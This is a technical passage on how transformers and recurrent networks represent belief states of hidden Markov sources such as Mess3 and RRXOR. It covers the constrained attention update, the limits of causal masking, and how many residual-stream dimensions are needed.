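The argument for belief states concerns prediction in general, so it should apply to any network that predicts well. In July 2025 Simplex, Shai and Riechers's research organisation, argued that the training data largely determine what a network represents on inputs like those it trained on. On this view, the architecture determines how the network computes the representation and affects how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

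Recurrent networks provide the main evidence about familiar inputs. Keenan Pepper found belief geometry in them at the hackathon where Goldstein presented his transformer. Riechers and colleagues then compared transformers with plain recurrent networks and with LSTMs and GRUs, which are recurrent networks with learned gates that control what stays in memory. Besides Mess3, they used two sources that no HMM with finitely many states can generate. The smallest generator of one is a single quantum bit, and that of the other is a mathematical system more general than quantum theory. Linear maps recovered essentially the same belief geometry from every architecture.

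For transformers and LSTMs, Riechers and colleagues also measured the angles between pairs of recovered beliefs. These matched the angles between the true beliefs with an R² of at least 0.99 on all three sources. On the two sources without a finite HMM, the same comparison with an approximate model that uses only the last three tokens gave an R² between 0.36 and 0.56. These results support the expectation that networks learn the geometry of the minimal generator, even when that generator is not an HMM.

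The architectures agree less than these figures suggest. Riechers and colleagues fitted a separate linear map to each network, using the same beliefs as the target each time. A good fit shows that a network contains the beliefs in linear form, but two networks could both give good fits and still organise most of their activity differently.

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studied transformers trained on the moves of a walker that takes 20 random steps on a grid and must finish at a fixed point. The moves determine the walker's position exactly. In one version, obstacles give three positions identical odds for the next step but different odds for later ones. The transformers represented these positions differently, although predicting the next step didn't require it. The first attention layer averages the moves so far, which gives the position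 divided by the number of steps, and the MLP after it converts this average into odds for the next move.

The researchers also ran the regression in reverse to see how much of the network's activity the state explains. They predicted the activations after the first attention layer from three numbers: the two coordinates of the average move and the logarithm of the step count. These accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in the activations. An ordinary probe can succeed by using directions with almost no variance, but such directions couldn't produce this result. The result still doesn't show that the network uses the three numbers.

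The same researchers trained 60 recurrent networks (LSTMs or GRUs), which reached the same loss as the transformers. Probes could also recover the three numbers from these networks, but the numbers accounted for only part of the variation in the networks' memory. The recurrent networks tracked the walker's position without isolating it at a separate stage. This fits the view that the data determine which information a network needs and the architecture determines how the network organises it.

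The part of Simplex's claim about unfamiliar inputs has much less support. It is plausible, because training pushes all architectures towards the same predictions on the training distribution but does not determine their predictions on other inputs. However, Simplex presented it as future research, and the grid-walker experiments did not test any change in the type of input.

It is easier to study how the architecture affects the computation, because the intermediate steps are visible in the activations. In a transformer trained on Mess3, the activations in the residual stream between the first attention layer and its MLP have a geometry that differs from the Bayesian one. Piotrowski and colleagues derived this geometry from the limits of attention.

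## How one attention layer approximates belief updating

Bayesian updating revises an earlier belief at each token, but the first attention layer of a transformer receives no earlier belief. The layer's input vector at each position depends only on that position and the token there, so the information a head copies from position s to position d can't reflect the tokens before s. The head can only take an attention-weighted sum of these vectors.

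Piotrowski and colleagues worked out what belief updating would look like under this restriction and compared the result with the activations of small trained networks. They trained a separate one-layer transformer on Mess3 for each combination of x and α. Each had a 64-dimensional residual stream and one or two attention heads. They recorded the activations for every context of up to ten tokens.

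### Adding up the evidence of single tokens

Let T(z) be the matrix that the update rule uses for token z. Summing these matrices over all tokens gives T, which contains the probabilities of moving from one hidden state to another, whichever token appears. Let π be the long-run probabilities of the hidden states, which serve as the belief before any token is seen. A step whose token is not observed leaves π unchanged, so πT = π.

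An observer who sees only the token z arrives at the belief

p(z) = πT(z) / sum(πT(z))

If n more steps pass and the observer sees none of their tokens, each step multiplies the belief by T, and it becomes p(z)Tⁿ. This differs from π by (p(z) − π)Tⁿ, which is the effect that one token has n steps later on an observer who has seen nothing else. The constrained belief update adds up these effects for all the tokens in the context:

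r = π + sum of (p(zₛ) − π) · T^(d − s) over all positions s ≤ d

In Mess3 with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the three states are equally likely at first, so a single A leads to the belief (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If a B follows, Bayes' rule first accounts for the possible move between states, which changes the belief to (0.48, 0.26, 0.26). It then multiplies the entries by 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the probabilities of a B in each state, and rescales the result to (0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

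The constrained update starts from equal odds. It adds (−0.133, 0.267, −0.133) for the B and (0.147, −0.073, −0.073) for the A, whose effect has faded to 55% of its original size. The total, (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), is close enough to the exact belief to make little difference to the forecast. The exact belief gives A, B and C chances of 32.9%, 37.3% and 29.8% of coming next, and the constrained one gives 33.6%, 37.6% and 28.8%.

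In their preprint, Piotrowski and colleagues use a simplified formula for p(z) in Mess3 that doesn't quite match Bayes' rule. They compute the belief that follows from each starting state and the token, then average the three beliefs equally. Bayes' rule would give more weight to the starting states that were more likely to produce the token. For an A with the settings above, the equal average is (0.522, 0.239, 0.239), while the true posterior is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Because Mess3 is symmetric across its three states, the simplified formula shrinks every token's effect by the same factor, about 0.71. The geometry keeps its shape, and a linear map from the network to the triangle can correct the difference in size. On a source without this symmetry, the simplified formula could predict the wrong shape.

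### From matrix powers to attention weights

The formula multiplies each token's effect by a power of the matrix T, whereas an attention head can only multiply a value vector by a number. For Mess3 this difference doesn't matter, because each unobserved step rescales a token's effect by ζ = 1 − 3x without changing its direction. This factor is an eigenvalue of T, and it applies to every vector whose entries sum to zero, as the entries of a token's effect do. A token n steps back therefore contributes ζⁿ · (p(z) − π), a fixed vector for each token multiplied by a number that depends only on distance.

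Piotrowski and colleagues then assumed that some linear map takes the residual stream after attention to r, and matched the two expressions term by term. This leads to detailed predictions about a trained network:

- The attention that later positions pay to a given token falls by the factor ζ with each further step.
- Value vectors for the same token are parallel wherever the token occurs, and point along p(z) − π in the plane of the triangle.
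- A value vector is shorter where its position receives more attention from the next one, so that the product comes out right.
- Token embeddings lie along the same lines, because the embedding and the position's attention to itself together supply the effect of the current token.

Attention weights must also sum to one at every position. The table shows one way to reconcile this constraint with a steady decay for x = 0.15 (ζ = 0.55), in which the update comes entirely from attention and the embedding contributes nothing.

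| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from position 1 | 1 | | | |
| Attention from position 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | | |
| Attention from position 3 | 0.3025 | 0.2475 | 0.45 | |
| Attention from position 4 | 0.1664 | 0.1361 | 0.2475 | 0.45 |
| Value vector, as a multiple of p(z) − π | 1 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.22 |

Multiplying the weights from position 4 by the value vectors gives 0.166, 0.3025, 0.55 and 1, which are the powers of 0.55 that the formula requires. Position 1 receives extra weight because it takes up the attention that would otherwise go to tokens before the start of the text, so its value vector has to be shorter. In the trained networks, attention from position 2 to position 1 was also much larger than between any other neighbours, and the value vector at position 1 was correspondingly short.

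Most sources have more than one eigenvalue besides 1. The effect of a token then splits into parts that fade at different rates, and a head whose weights fall at a single rate can match only one of them. Before running an experiment on this, Simplex registered a prediction for training data that combined the outputs of two independent Mess3 sources. If both sources had an eigenvalue of 0.7, one head would handle both, with weights of 0.7 to the power of distance. If the eigenvalues were 0.7 and 0.3, the network would use separate heads, each with its own rate of decay.

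### How closely trained networks follow the formula

In the Mess3 networks, attention to a token n steps back was approximately ζⁿ, and the value vectors for each token were parallel. The attention weights depended mainly on distance, although attention can also depend on the tokens at both positions. The embeddings also lay along the predicted lines, but those at the first two positions pointed the opposite way. Piotrowski and colleagues don't know why.

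The geometry of the activations after the attention layer provides separate evidence. The researchers plotted it with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most without using the true beliefs. Unlike an ordinary linear probe, this method can't produce a match by picking out a direction with almost no variance. For x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, two directions accounted for 89% of the variation after attention, and the activations formed the pattern that the constrained update predicts. This pattern often differs visibly from that of the exact beliefs. Simplex describes the agreement between the activations and the prediction as good but imperfect.

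The formula was close for α between 0.2 and 0.6. Outside this range, the deviations grew gradually while the overall structure stayed similar. Shai and colleagues used α = 0.85, so the formula is a less reliable guide to the network in which they found the fractal.

A calculation suggests why α matters. Define the strength of a token as

a = (3α − 1)/2

which is 0 when tokens carry no information and 1 when they reveal the state. The effect of a single token is proportional to a. If we expand the exact belief in powers of a, the terms proportional to a are exactly the constrained update. The terms in a² come from pairs of tokens, and higher powers come from larger groups. Adding up separate effects is therefore nearly exact when each token is weak evidence. The value of a² is 0.04 at α = 0.2 and 0.16 at α = 0.6, but 0.60 at α = 0.85.

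The constrained update is also not always the most accurate rule that adds one vector per token. Successive tokens in Mess3 often reflect the same hidden state, so the formula counts some of their evidence more than once. A least-squares calculation for long contexts gives weights that fall faster with distance. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the best factor is about 0.47 per step instead of 0.55. With x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, it is about 0.49 instead of 0.85. These factors don't predict what a real network will learn, because training doesn't minimise the squared error of the attention layer's output, which an MLP still has to process. They do show that departing from the formula can help a network more when tokens are informative.

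### What the MLP has to repair

The double counting is easiest to see when the same token repeats. After one A, Bayes' rule assigns a higher probability to another, so the next A changes the belief less. The constrained update computes the effect of each A as if that A were the only token in the text.

| Context | Exact, x = 0.15, α = 0.6 | Constrained | Exact, x = 0.05, α = 0.85 | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
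| A | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) | the same | (0.850, 0.075, 0.075) | the same |
| A, B | (0.316, 0.513, 0.171) | (0.347, 0.527, 0.127) | (0.355, 0.593, 0.052) | (0.514, 0.630, −0.145) |
| A, A | (0.735, 0.133, 0.133) | (0.747, 0.127, 0.127) | (0.975, 0.013, 0.013) | (1.289, −0.145, −0.145) |
| a long run of A | (0.818, 0.091, 0.091) | (0.926, 0.037, 0.037) | (0.989, 0.005, 0.005) | (3.778, −1.389, −1.389) |

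With the settings on the left, the constrained update is overconfident after a long run, but its output is still a list of probabilities. With the settings on the right, two tokens are enough to push the output outside the triangle. After three As, treating the output as a belief would give A a 121% chance of coming next and B and C about −10% each.

For x = 0.15, the sum stays inside the triangle in every context when α is between about 0.18 and 0.63. This is close to the range in which the trained networks matched the formula well, but it may be a coincidence, because the residual stream can also hold vectors outside the triangle, and these cause no problem if the MLP can turn them into something the unembedding can use.

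The MLP can't access the earlier tokens, so it has to compute the correct belief from what attention has brought to its position. In principle, it could do this even if attention supplied only the constrained sum. With either of the settings in the table, the 88,572 contexts of one to ten tokens all give different sums, so a large enough MLP could map each sum as close as desired to the corresponding exact belief.

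However, the MLP's task is harder when contexts with different beliefs have nearly equal sums. With x = 0.05 and α = 0.85, the contexts ABBA and BAAB have sums of (0.761, 0.729, −0.490) and (0.729, 0.761, −0.490). Their exact beliefs are (0.542, 0.427, 0.031) and (0.427, 0.542, 0.031), which are more than three times as far apart. The MLP must stretch the plane here, but compress it severely where long runs of one token end up. Piotrowski and colleagues observed both stretching and compression in trained networks, where the MLP bent the pattern towards the exact belief geometry while keeping separate regions apart. They have no formula for the map the MLP learns.

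Farrugia-Roberts explains that the probe error levelled off because a finite transformer can't compute the exact beliefs, and he cites the constrained update as support. But the derivation covers only what one attention layer can add up. It sets no lower limit on the error after an MLP, let alone after the four layers of his network. A network of fixed size may well be unable to compute the exact beliefs, but showing this would need a separate argument.

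Larger networks can come very close to the exact calculation. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a transformer with 2.68 million parameters learned to track the hidden state of an HMM over sequences of 20 tokens. The entropy of its output differed from the exact value by an average of 0.000075 bits. On sequences of 50 tokens, longer than any in training, the difference rose to about 0.03 bits. Later layers can build on what earlier layers have combined, which a single attention layer can't do.

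### Why some sources need a second head

When x is greater than 1/3, the eigenvalue 1 − 3x is negative, so an A is evidence for state 1 at even distances and against it at odd distances. At x = 1/2, the largest possible value, the source never stays in the same state, and the eigenvalue is −0.5. With α = 0.6, a single A gives a belief of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). After one unobserved step, the belief is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and state 1 is the least likely. After another, the belief is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and state 1 is the most likely again.

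One head can't reproduce this alternation because its attention weights are never negative and its value vector for an A points the same way whichever later position attends to it. Two heads can if their value vectors for each token point in opposite directions. One head then supplies the positive contributions from even distances and the other the negative ones from odd distances.

Piotrowski and colleagues found this division of labour in trained networks. When the eigenvalue was negative, a network with one head formed an incomplete version of the belief geometry and predicted less well. With two heads, the attention patterns combined into the predicted oscillation, and the final geometry closely matched the exact one. One layer with two heads was enough for good predictions at every setting of x and α they tried. This is some of the strongest evidence for the theory, because the theory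 correctly predicted from a property of the source how many heads the network would need.

Adding dimensions doesn't always compensate for a missing head. *Two (narrow) Heads Are Better than (an Arbitrarily Wide) One* proves this for a different task, selecting endpoints of arrows in a directed graph. If the graph contains a cycle, a network with one attention layer, one head and no MLP can't solve the task, however wide it is and however precise its numbers are. The obstacle differs from a negative eigenvalue, and the proof may not apply to ordinary transformers, which have MLPs.

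The match between heads and eigenvalues is also less exact in larger models. When the first layer has many heads, the computation can be split among them in many ways, so the predictions for individual heads no longer hold.

### RRXOR and the limits of the formula

RRXOR is harder for the formula than Mess3 because its tokens matter mainly in combination. The table shows what happens to an observer of RRXOR who sees a 0 and then misses a token.

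| | "start of cycle" | "first bit was 0" | "first bit was 1" | "0 next" | "1 next" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any token | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Just after a 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| One unobserved step later | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Observing a 0 rules out the state "first bit was 1" and makes "first bit was 0" more likely. But both states lead to "0 next" and "1 next" with equal probability, so the distinction disappears after one unobserved step. The same happens after observing a 1. So in the constrained update, every token except the latest contributes exactly zero.

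The constrained update would predict RRXOR poorly. After the tokens 0, 1, it uses only the 1 and gives even odds for the next token. The exact belief is split equally between the states "start of cycle", "first bit was 1" and "1 next", so the probability of another 1 is 2/3. The constrained update gives even odds in every context, so its loss is one bit per token. This is because, as Shai and colleagues note, RRXOR's tokens have no pairwise correlation and all of its structure is of higher order.

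Trained transformers do better than this, so they must use earlier tokens in a way the formula leaves out. In the formula, a head can pass on only what a token implies about the state by itself. A real head can also copy a bit into a direction of the residual stream that doesn't represent a belief, and an MLP can then combine that bit with another. Neither bit would contribute to the belief until the MLP combines them.

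Participants in a 2025 hackathon on AI safety and physics analysed a transformer trained on RRXOR, with four layers, four heads per layer and no layer normalisation. The lowest possible loss was 89% of the model's loss. This measure is lenient, since giving both symbols equal probability every time would score at least 67%. The participants could still recover the belief geometry by combining activations from all the layers, as Shai and colleagues had done.

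They then looked for the features that the theory predicts for Mess3. Attention did fall with distance in most heads, but this happened in the last layer, whereas in the Mess3 networks it happened in the first. Value vectors clustered loosely by token but lacked the sharply parallel directions found in the Mess3 networks. The evidence comes from a single network with a short training run. The team corrected errors in its original analysis before reporting these findings and regards them as preliminary.

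If the decay is real, the theory doesn't explain its rate. The eigenvalues of RRXOR's transition matrix are either zero or of size one, so information about a past state either vanishes at once or, in the case of the phase, lasts indefinitely, rather than declining gradually. The rate might instead reflect how quickly an observer synchronises to the source, since the chance that a wrong hypothesis about the phase survives does shrink gradually. The hackathon results don't test this, and they don't show which layers combine the bits or how the network works out the phase.

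## What causal masking forbids and what it leaves open

The constrained update describes what a single attention layer can add up. More layers relax that limit, but the causal mask applies to every layer, so no computation at a position can use information from later tokens. How much the mask harms a network's model of the source depends on which beliefs are needed for prediction.

### Filtering and smoothing

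Filtering means estimating the current hidden state from the tokens so far. For an HMM, the filter that *Dual Filter* (2025) defines is the belief state. Smoothing means estimating an earlier state with the help of tokens that came after it.

The table shows both for an observer of Zero-One-Random who sees the tokens 1, 1.

| Moment that the belief concerns | Before any token | After seeing 1 | After seeing 1, 1 |
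|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first token | equal odds | 2/3 "1 next", 1/3 "random bit next" | "1 next" |
| After the first token | | 2/3 "random bit next", 1/3 "0 next" | "random bit next" |
| After the second token | | | "0 next" |

The lowest entry in each column is the filtered belief, and the entries above it are smoothed. The second 1 removes the uncertainty about the current state and the two earlier ones.

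Next-token prediction requires only filtering. When the model makes a forecast after the first 1, the second hasn't appeared yet. Once it has, the model forecasts from a position that can attend to both. The mask therefore hides no information that is available at the time of the forecast.

Predicting some texts requires conclusions about the past. A detective story may reveal on its last page who was in the library at nine o'clock, and the next sentence may depend on who it was. But a fact about the past that can still affect later tokens is part of the present hidden state, because pasts that lead to different futures belong to different causal states. A correct filtered belief at the latest position therefore already includes that fact.

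### Where a revision has to happen

In a transformer that reads 1, 1, the vectors at the first position can support at best the odds of 2/3 and 1/3, however many layers the network has. The second position can read both tokens and compute that the next token is 0. It could also compute the previous state, but it would have to store the result in its own residual stream. That isn't necessary here, because the current state is enough for every forecast.

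A late token can require more memory or more layers. Suppose a text lists a long series of moves through a building with K rooms, where the effect of each move depends on the current room, and only the final token names the starting room. To prepare for every possible start, the position before the final token would need a list of where the walk ends from each room. This list takes up to K · log₂ K bits, which is 24 bits for eight rooms and about 10,000 for a thousand. The final position could then find the answer with a single lookup. Without the list, it must replay the walk, and each move that depends on the previous result may need another layer.

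On an open grid, the list shrinks to a single displacement, because the same moves produce the same displacement from every start. At the final token position, the model only has to add that displacement to the starting point. The work a late revision requires therefore depends on how the source's state changes.

Depth also matters because later positions can use a revision only in layers above the one where it occurs. Mozer and colleagues describe this problem for the word "bank", whose meaning a language model resolved only in its deeper layers.

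### The argument that a causal model cannot revise

One might conclude that causal models are unable to revise their world models at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. The vectors at a position depend only on the tokens up to that position.
2. Later tokens can change what one should believe about an earlier moment.
3. Some positions therefore hold beliefs that later evidence contradicts, and the network never corrects them there.
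4. The network's world model consists of the beliefs that each position holds about its own moment.
5. The network therefore can't revise its world model.

*ENTP* (Ewer, Chae and colleagues, 2024) proves the first premise. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, and the MLP processes each position separately, so adding tokens to the end of a text leaves all earlier outputs unchanged. The second premise is true of any source for which smoothing changes a belief, and the third follows.

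The fourth premise is the weak one. The model makes its forecast at the latest position, where it can attend to the whole text again. Mozer and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of transformers, argue that transformers succeed mainly because they can often retrieve the relevant tokens instead of tracking a state. An outdated belief at an earlier position harms the forecast only if the latest position relies on it without correcting it.

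However, above the first layer, the latest position attends to keys and values that earlier positions computed without the later tokens. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with "the old man the boat". "Man" looks like a noun until the last two words show that it is the verb. Its key can reflect only "the old man", so it may match poorly with a later query for the verb.

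This supports a weaker conclusion than the original one. A causal network can revise its representation of the source, but it must compute the revision at the latest positions, whereas an unmasked network could divide that computation among all positions.

### How much the mask can cost

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, prove that sharing the work can save many layers. Their task is a chain of L table lookups. The first lookup takes a starting value, and each later lookup takes the previous result and one entry of a query. The last result is the answer. The prompt gives the tables in reverse order of use, then the starting value, then the query.

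Without a mask, every position can read the query. Each table entry can then look up where its result leads in the next table, so it covers two steps of the chain. A second round of lookups extends this to four steps, and a third to eight. This doubling is consistent with the result that an unmasked network needs only on the order of log L layers. With a mask, the table positions can't read the query because it comes after them, so they can't use it to pick out the entries that will matter. The final position can still follow the chain one lookup at a time, and L + 1 layers are enough in a network whose width grows only as a power of log n, where n is the prompt length.

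The theorem says that L layers are not enough for a causal network if

H · d · p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L))

where H is the number of heads, d the dimensions per head and p the bits of precision. It requires L to be very small compared with n (at most about log log n), but it doesn't rest on any unproven conjecture about computation. The proof treats attention as an exchange of messages, in which later positions send queries and earlier ones reply but can't remember what they were asked.

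The bound is too weak to constrain models of realistic size. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256. In a two-layer network with 32 heads of 64 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, the product of heads, dimensions and bits is 2¹⁵, so the theorem would apply only if the prompt had at least 2³⁸⁴⁰ tokens. The result shows that the mask limits transformers in principle, but not that it limits current models on texts of ordinary length.

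Ewer and colleagues instead compared masked networks with unmasked ones that also predict the next token. An unmasked network has to recompute every position whenever a token arrives, but it still has no access to later tokens because it receives only the text so far. With one layer, the mask doesn't change the prediction, because the latest position reads only embeddings, which no other token has affected. With two or more layers, each kind of network can compute some functions that the other can't match exactly. The proofs allow inputs of unlimited size and don't address approximation, so this difference might disappear if small errors are allowed.

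Ewer and colleagues' practical example is a counting task called Count3. Given n numbers, the network must count the pairs that add up with the latest number to a multiple of n, and give that count modulo n. Both the latest number and the divisor change at every step, so the network can't reuse its earlier answers. They show that an unmasked network can do this with fixed depth and width, provided its precision grows with log n. They argue that a causal network of fixed width would need depth proportional to n.

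The second half of this argument depends on a conjecture that seems doubtful as stated. It says that any program for Count3 needs either about n² steps after seeing the latest number or about n stored values specific to that n. But if all the numbers are smaller than n, as Ewer and colleagues assume, a program can keep a running tally of how often each number has occurred. It updates one entry per token and can then count the pairs in about n steps. Attention has no obvious way to make all those lookups at once, so causal networks may still need great depth, but proving this would take another argument.

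The experiments are more convincing. Small causal transformers failed to learn Count3 on sequences of 64 numbers, while unmasked ones learned it almost perfectly. GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model also struggled after fine-tuning. A related task fixed the divisor, used the first number instead of the latest, and required only determining whether a suitable pair existed. Causal transformers got more than 99.9% of sequences entirely right on that task, so they can handle relations among three numbers when they can reuse what they computed at earlier positions.

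On ordinary web text the difference was small. The unmasked network reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) of 104.6, compared with 110.5 for the causal one. But the unmasked network takes on the order of n³ operations to generate a text of n tokens, instead of n², so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the mask from the effect of extra computation.

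### What the mask supplies

The mask also gives the network information about order, which matters for any source whose hidden state changes. Unmasked attention treats its input as an unordered collection, as *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) explains, so developers usually add a position encoding, a signal that marks each token's position.

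Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained causal models without positional encodings. At 1.3 billion parameters, perplexity was 13.10, compared with 13.05 with learned encodings and 12.51 with the best alternative. Unmasked models trained to fill in missing words needed the encodings, and their perplexity rose from about 4 to 147 without them. Probes recovered absolute positions from the middle layers of the causal model without encodings about as well as from a model with learned encodings. Shuffling the earlier tokens raised the former model's loss from about 4 to about 11, so it used their order.

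Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the mask lets a model count the tokens before each position. If every text begins with the same marker, for example, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the marker a weight of 1/d at position d. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that probes could estimate positions even from a causal network whose random weights were never trained, and did better when the network had more layers.

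Stacking masked layers also gives more weight to tokens near the start of the text. The table shows how much each of three tokens contributes to the third position when every position spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it may read.

| Attention layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

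The first token gains influence because it also contributes indirectly, through every position that has attended to it. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that its share of the total contribution approaches 1 as the number of layers grows, provided the weights stay bounded. Attention that decays with distance counteracts this at any given depth. If the decay were 0.55 per step in every layer, as it was in the first layer of some Mess3 networks, then by the paper's formula the token about three positions back would contribute most in a four-layer stack.

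The proof covers attention but not the residual stream. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) includes it and finds that the collapse onto the first token is no longer inevitable. Influence is often greatest at both ends of the text and weakest in the middle. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, this theory predicted each position's influence with about 85% less error on average than the attention-only version.

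Wu and colleagues also tested Kazemnejad and colleagues' hypothesis that the mask lets a network simulate a position encoding. They trained two-layer networks on a retrieval task in which the answer was always in the first or last position. Networks with explicit encodings learned to favour both positions, while those with only the mask learned to favour the first. Wu and colleagues conclude that the mask provides a bias towards early tokens rather than a true encoding. But their networks had no MLPs between the attention layers, and the much larger models that Haviv and colleagues probed did contain absolute positions. An MLP may turn a crude count into a usable position.

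When a source's older tokens soon become irrelevant, a bias towards the start of the sequence is unhelpful, and training has to overcome it, as it did in the Mess3 networks.

### Giving the network a second reading

If missing context at early positions is a handicap, repeating the text should help, because every token in the second copy can attend to the entire first copy. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) uses this method to get better vector summaries of sentences. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) applies it to questions for Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models. Without step-by-step reasoning, repetition won 47 of 70 comparisons and lost none. With reasoning, its effect was neutral to slightly positive.

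These results fit the idea that the mask leaves early positions with poor representations, but the benefit could also arise because a second copy gives the network twice as many positions in which to compute. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) provides a partial check with models that process images. Qwen3-VL applies a causal mask to the parts of an image, while Gemma-3 lets them all attend to one another. If the mask is responsible, reversing the second copy of the image should help only Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL's score on one benchmark rose from 0.403 to 0.410, while Gemma-3's fell from 0.318 to 0.298. But the rise is tiny, and a second copy in random order worked as well as one in the original or reversed order, so the benefit seems to come from processing the full image again in any order.

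Song and colleagues changed the attention mechanism instead. In their design, CASTLE, later tokens update half of each token's key, while the other half and the values stay fixed. When the network predicts token t + 1, the key of an earlier token s can therefore reflect tokens s + 1 to t. The researchers trained CASTLE models on 50 billion tokens of text and compared them with ordinary transformers with about the same number of parameters. CASTLE's loss was lower by 0.006 at 160 million parameters and by 0.025 to 0.036 at three larger sizes, up to 1.3 billion.

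CASTLE gives the network the same tokens as an ordinary transformer, so the improvement must come from making the information in them easier to use. Song and colleagues suggest that the updated keys help the network capture global context. They measured loss and benchmark scores, which don't show whether the network also tracks hidden states better.

### Predicting backwards

A predictor that reads an irreversible source backward may need to remember more or less than one that reads it forward, but the lowest achievable loss is the same in both directions. In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) trained identical networks to predict either the next token or the previous one.

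In practice, forward prediction was easier. At 405 million parameters, the backward loss was 0.76% higher in English and 2.65% higher in French. The gap appeared in every other language tested, and it grew with context length and generally with model size. The smallest English model, however, did slightly better backwards. Larger recurrent networks also did better forwards, so the asymmetry comes from the text, not the mask.

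A synthetic dataset suggests one cause. Each string gives two prime numbers and then their product. Reading forwards, the network must multiply, but reading backwards, it must recognise and factor the product. Both directions have the same minimum loss of 17.64 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The forward model reached a loss of about 22 nats and the backward model about 30.

In the random insertion process, the backward reader needs an extra causal state. At the midpoint of a prime-number string, by contrast, readers in both directions must remember the same amount, because the primes and their product determine each other. The readers differ in the computation they need to use that memory. Papadopoulos and colleagues propose that natural language, too, contains relations that are simpler to compute forwards, but their experiments don't distinguish this from a difference in state size.

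### Networks that read both ways

A network can also learn from both directions at once. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) adds a second encoder that reads the rest of the text backwards, and trains the system to predict the previous token as well as the next. The paper reports that this produces a belief state, a single compact summary of everything relevant to the future, whereas forward-only training doesn't. On a task of finding a path through a star-shaped graph, removing either the backward encoder or the previous-token prediction left the system guessing among the valid paths.

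This is compatible with the belief geometry that Shai and colleagues found in forward-only networks, because their RRXOR network represented that geometry across several layers rather than in one vector.

Masked diffusion models have no causal mask. They start from a text in which some or all tokens are hidden and fill them in over several passes, with attention running in both directions. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that with a constant number of passes, these models are no more powerful than standard transformers and can't recognise every regular language (a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can check). With about log N passes for an input of length N, they can recognise them all. The repeated passes therefore help them track such a machine, rather than the missing mask. Unmasked attention even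 makes left-to-right processing harder, because reproducing a causal mask exactly takes quadratically more output space.

The proofs assume that the model can choose which tokens to fill in first and can later replace them. If it fills them in in random order and gets every conditional probability right, extra passes add no power, because it could already give the final answer in one pass.

Experiments on diffusion models have mostly addressed other questions. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) trained both kinds of model on identical data and compared their speed of learning, fluency and diversity. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) is more relevant, but it uses "world model" for a system that writes out the next state of an environment as text. It argues that diffusion avoids a problem with left-to-right generation,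 where one wrong detail causes errors in the rest of the description. This argument concerns errors in the output rather than beliefs about a hidden state.

A probe could test directly whether a network trained to fill in hidden tokens learns the smoothed belief, using a small source such as Mess3 with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6. If the text is an A, a hidden token and a B, the filtered belief at the hidden token is (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) and the smoothed belief is about (0.39, 0.39, 0.21). A causal network can represent only the filtered belief at that position, whereas a network trained to fill in the gap needs the smoothed one.

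## How many dimensions the residual stream needs

Next-token prediction requires only the filtered belief, but even that can be too large for one position to hold. A belief over n hidden states has n − 1 independent numbers. Shai and colleagues (2024) inferred that to reach minimal loss, a model needs as many residual-stream dimensions as the minimal generator has states. By that rule, a source with a million hidden states would require a network a million dimensions wide.

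Their experiments did not test the rule, because both networks had 64 dimensions and the beliefs needed only two and four. The inference assumes that the network stores beliefs linearly, that each position holds the entire belief, and that the network represents the joint state of the source instead of its separate parts. It also counts each dimension as one coordinate, although how much information a coordinate can hold depends on its precision.

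### Linear storage and limited precision

A linear probe computes Wa + c from the activation vector a. If a has d entries, the results can spread over at most d dimensions, so the probe can recover beliefs that spread over n − 1 dimensions only if d ≥ n − 1.

Good prediction doesn't require such a map, as the hand-set transformer for RRXOR showed. When the preceding tokens determine the state, a network could store the state's number in binary, using 20 dimensions for a million states, and an MLP could decode that number.

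With unlimited precision, a single number could contain a whole text in its digits. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) describes a task on which precision can replace width. For an input of length n, one attention layer can solve the task with a constant number of dimensions if its numbers have on the order of n bits. But if the precision grows more slowly than any power of n, the number of dimensions has to grow as a power of n. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) shows that a layer with one head and one-dimensional values needs at least m/2 bits of precision to determine whether two strings of m bits are equal.

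Extra width and precision also stop helping at some point. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves this for one-layer networks with attention but no MLP. If such a network can compute a function, it can do so with a width and precision bounded in terms of the number of heads, output labels, token values and positions.

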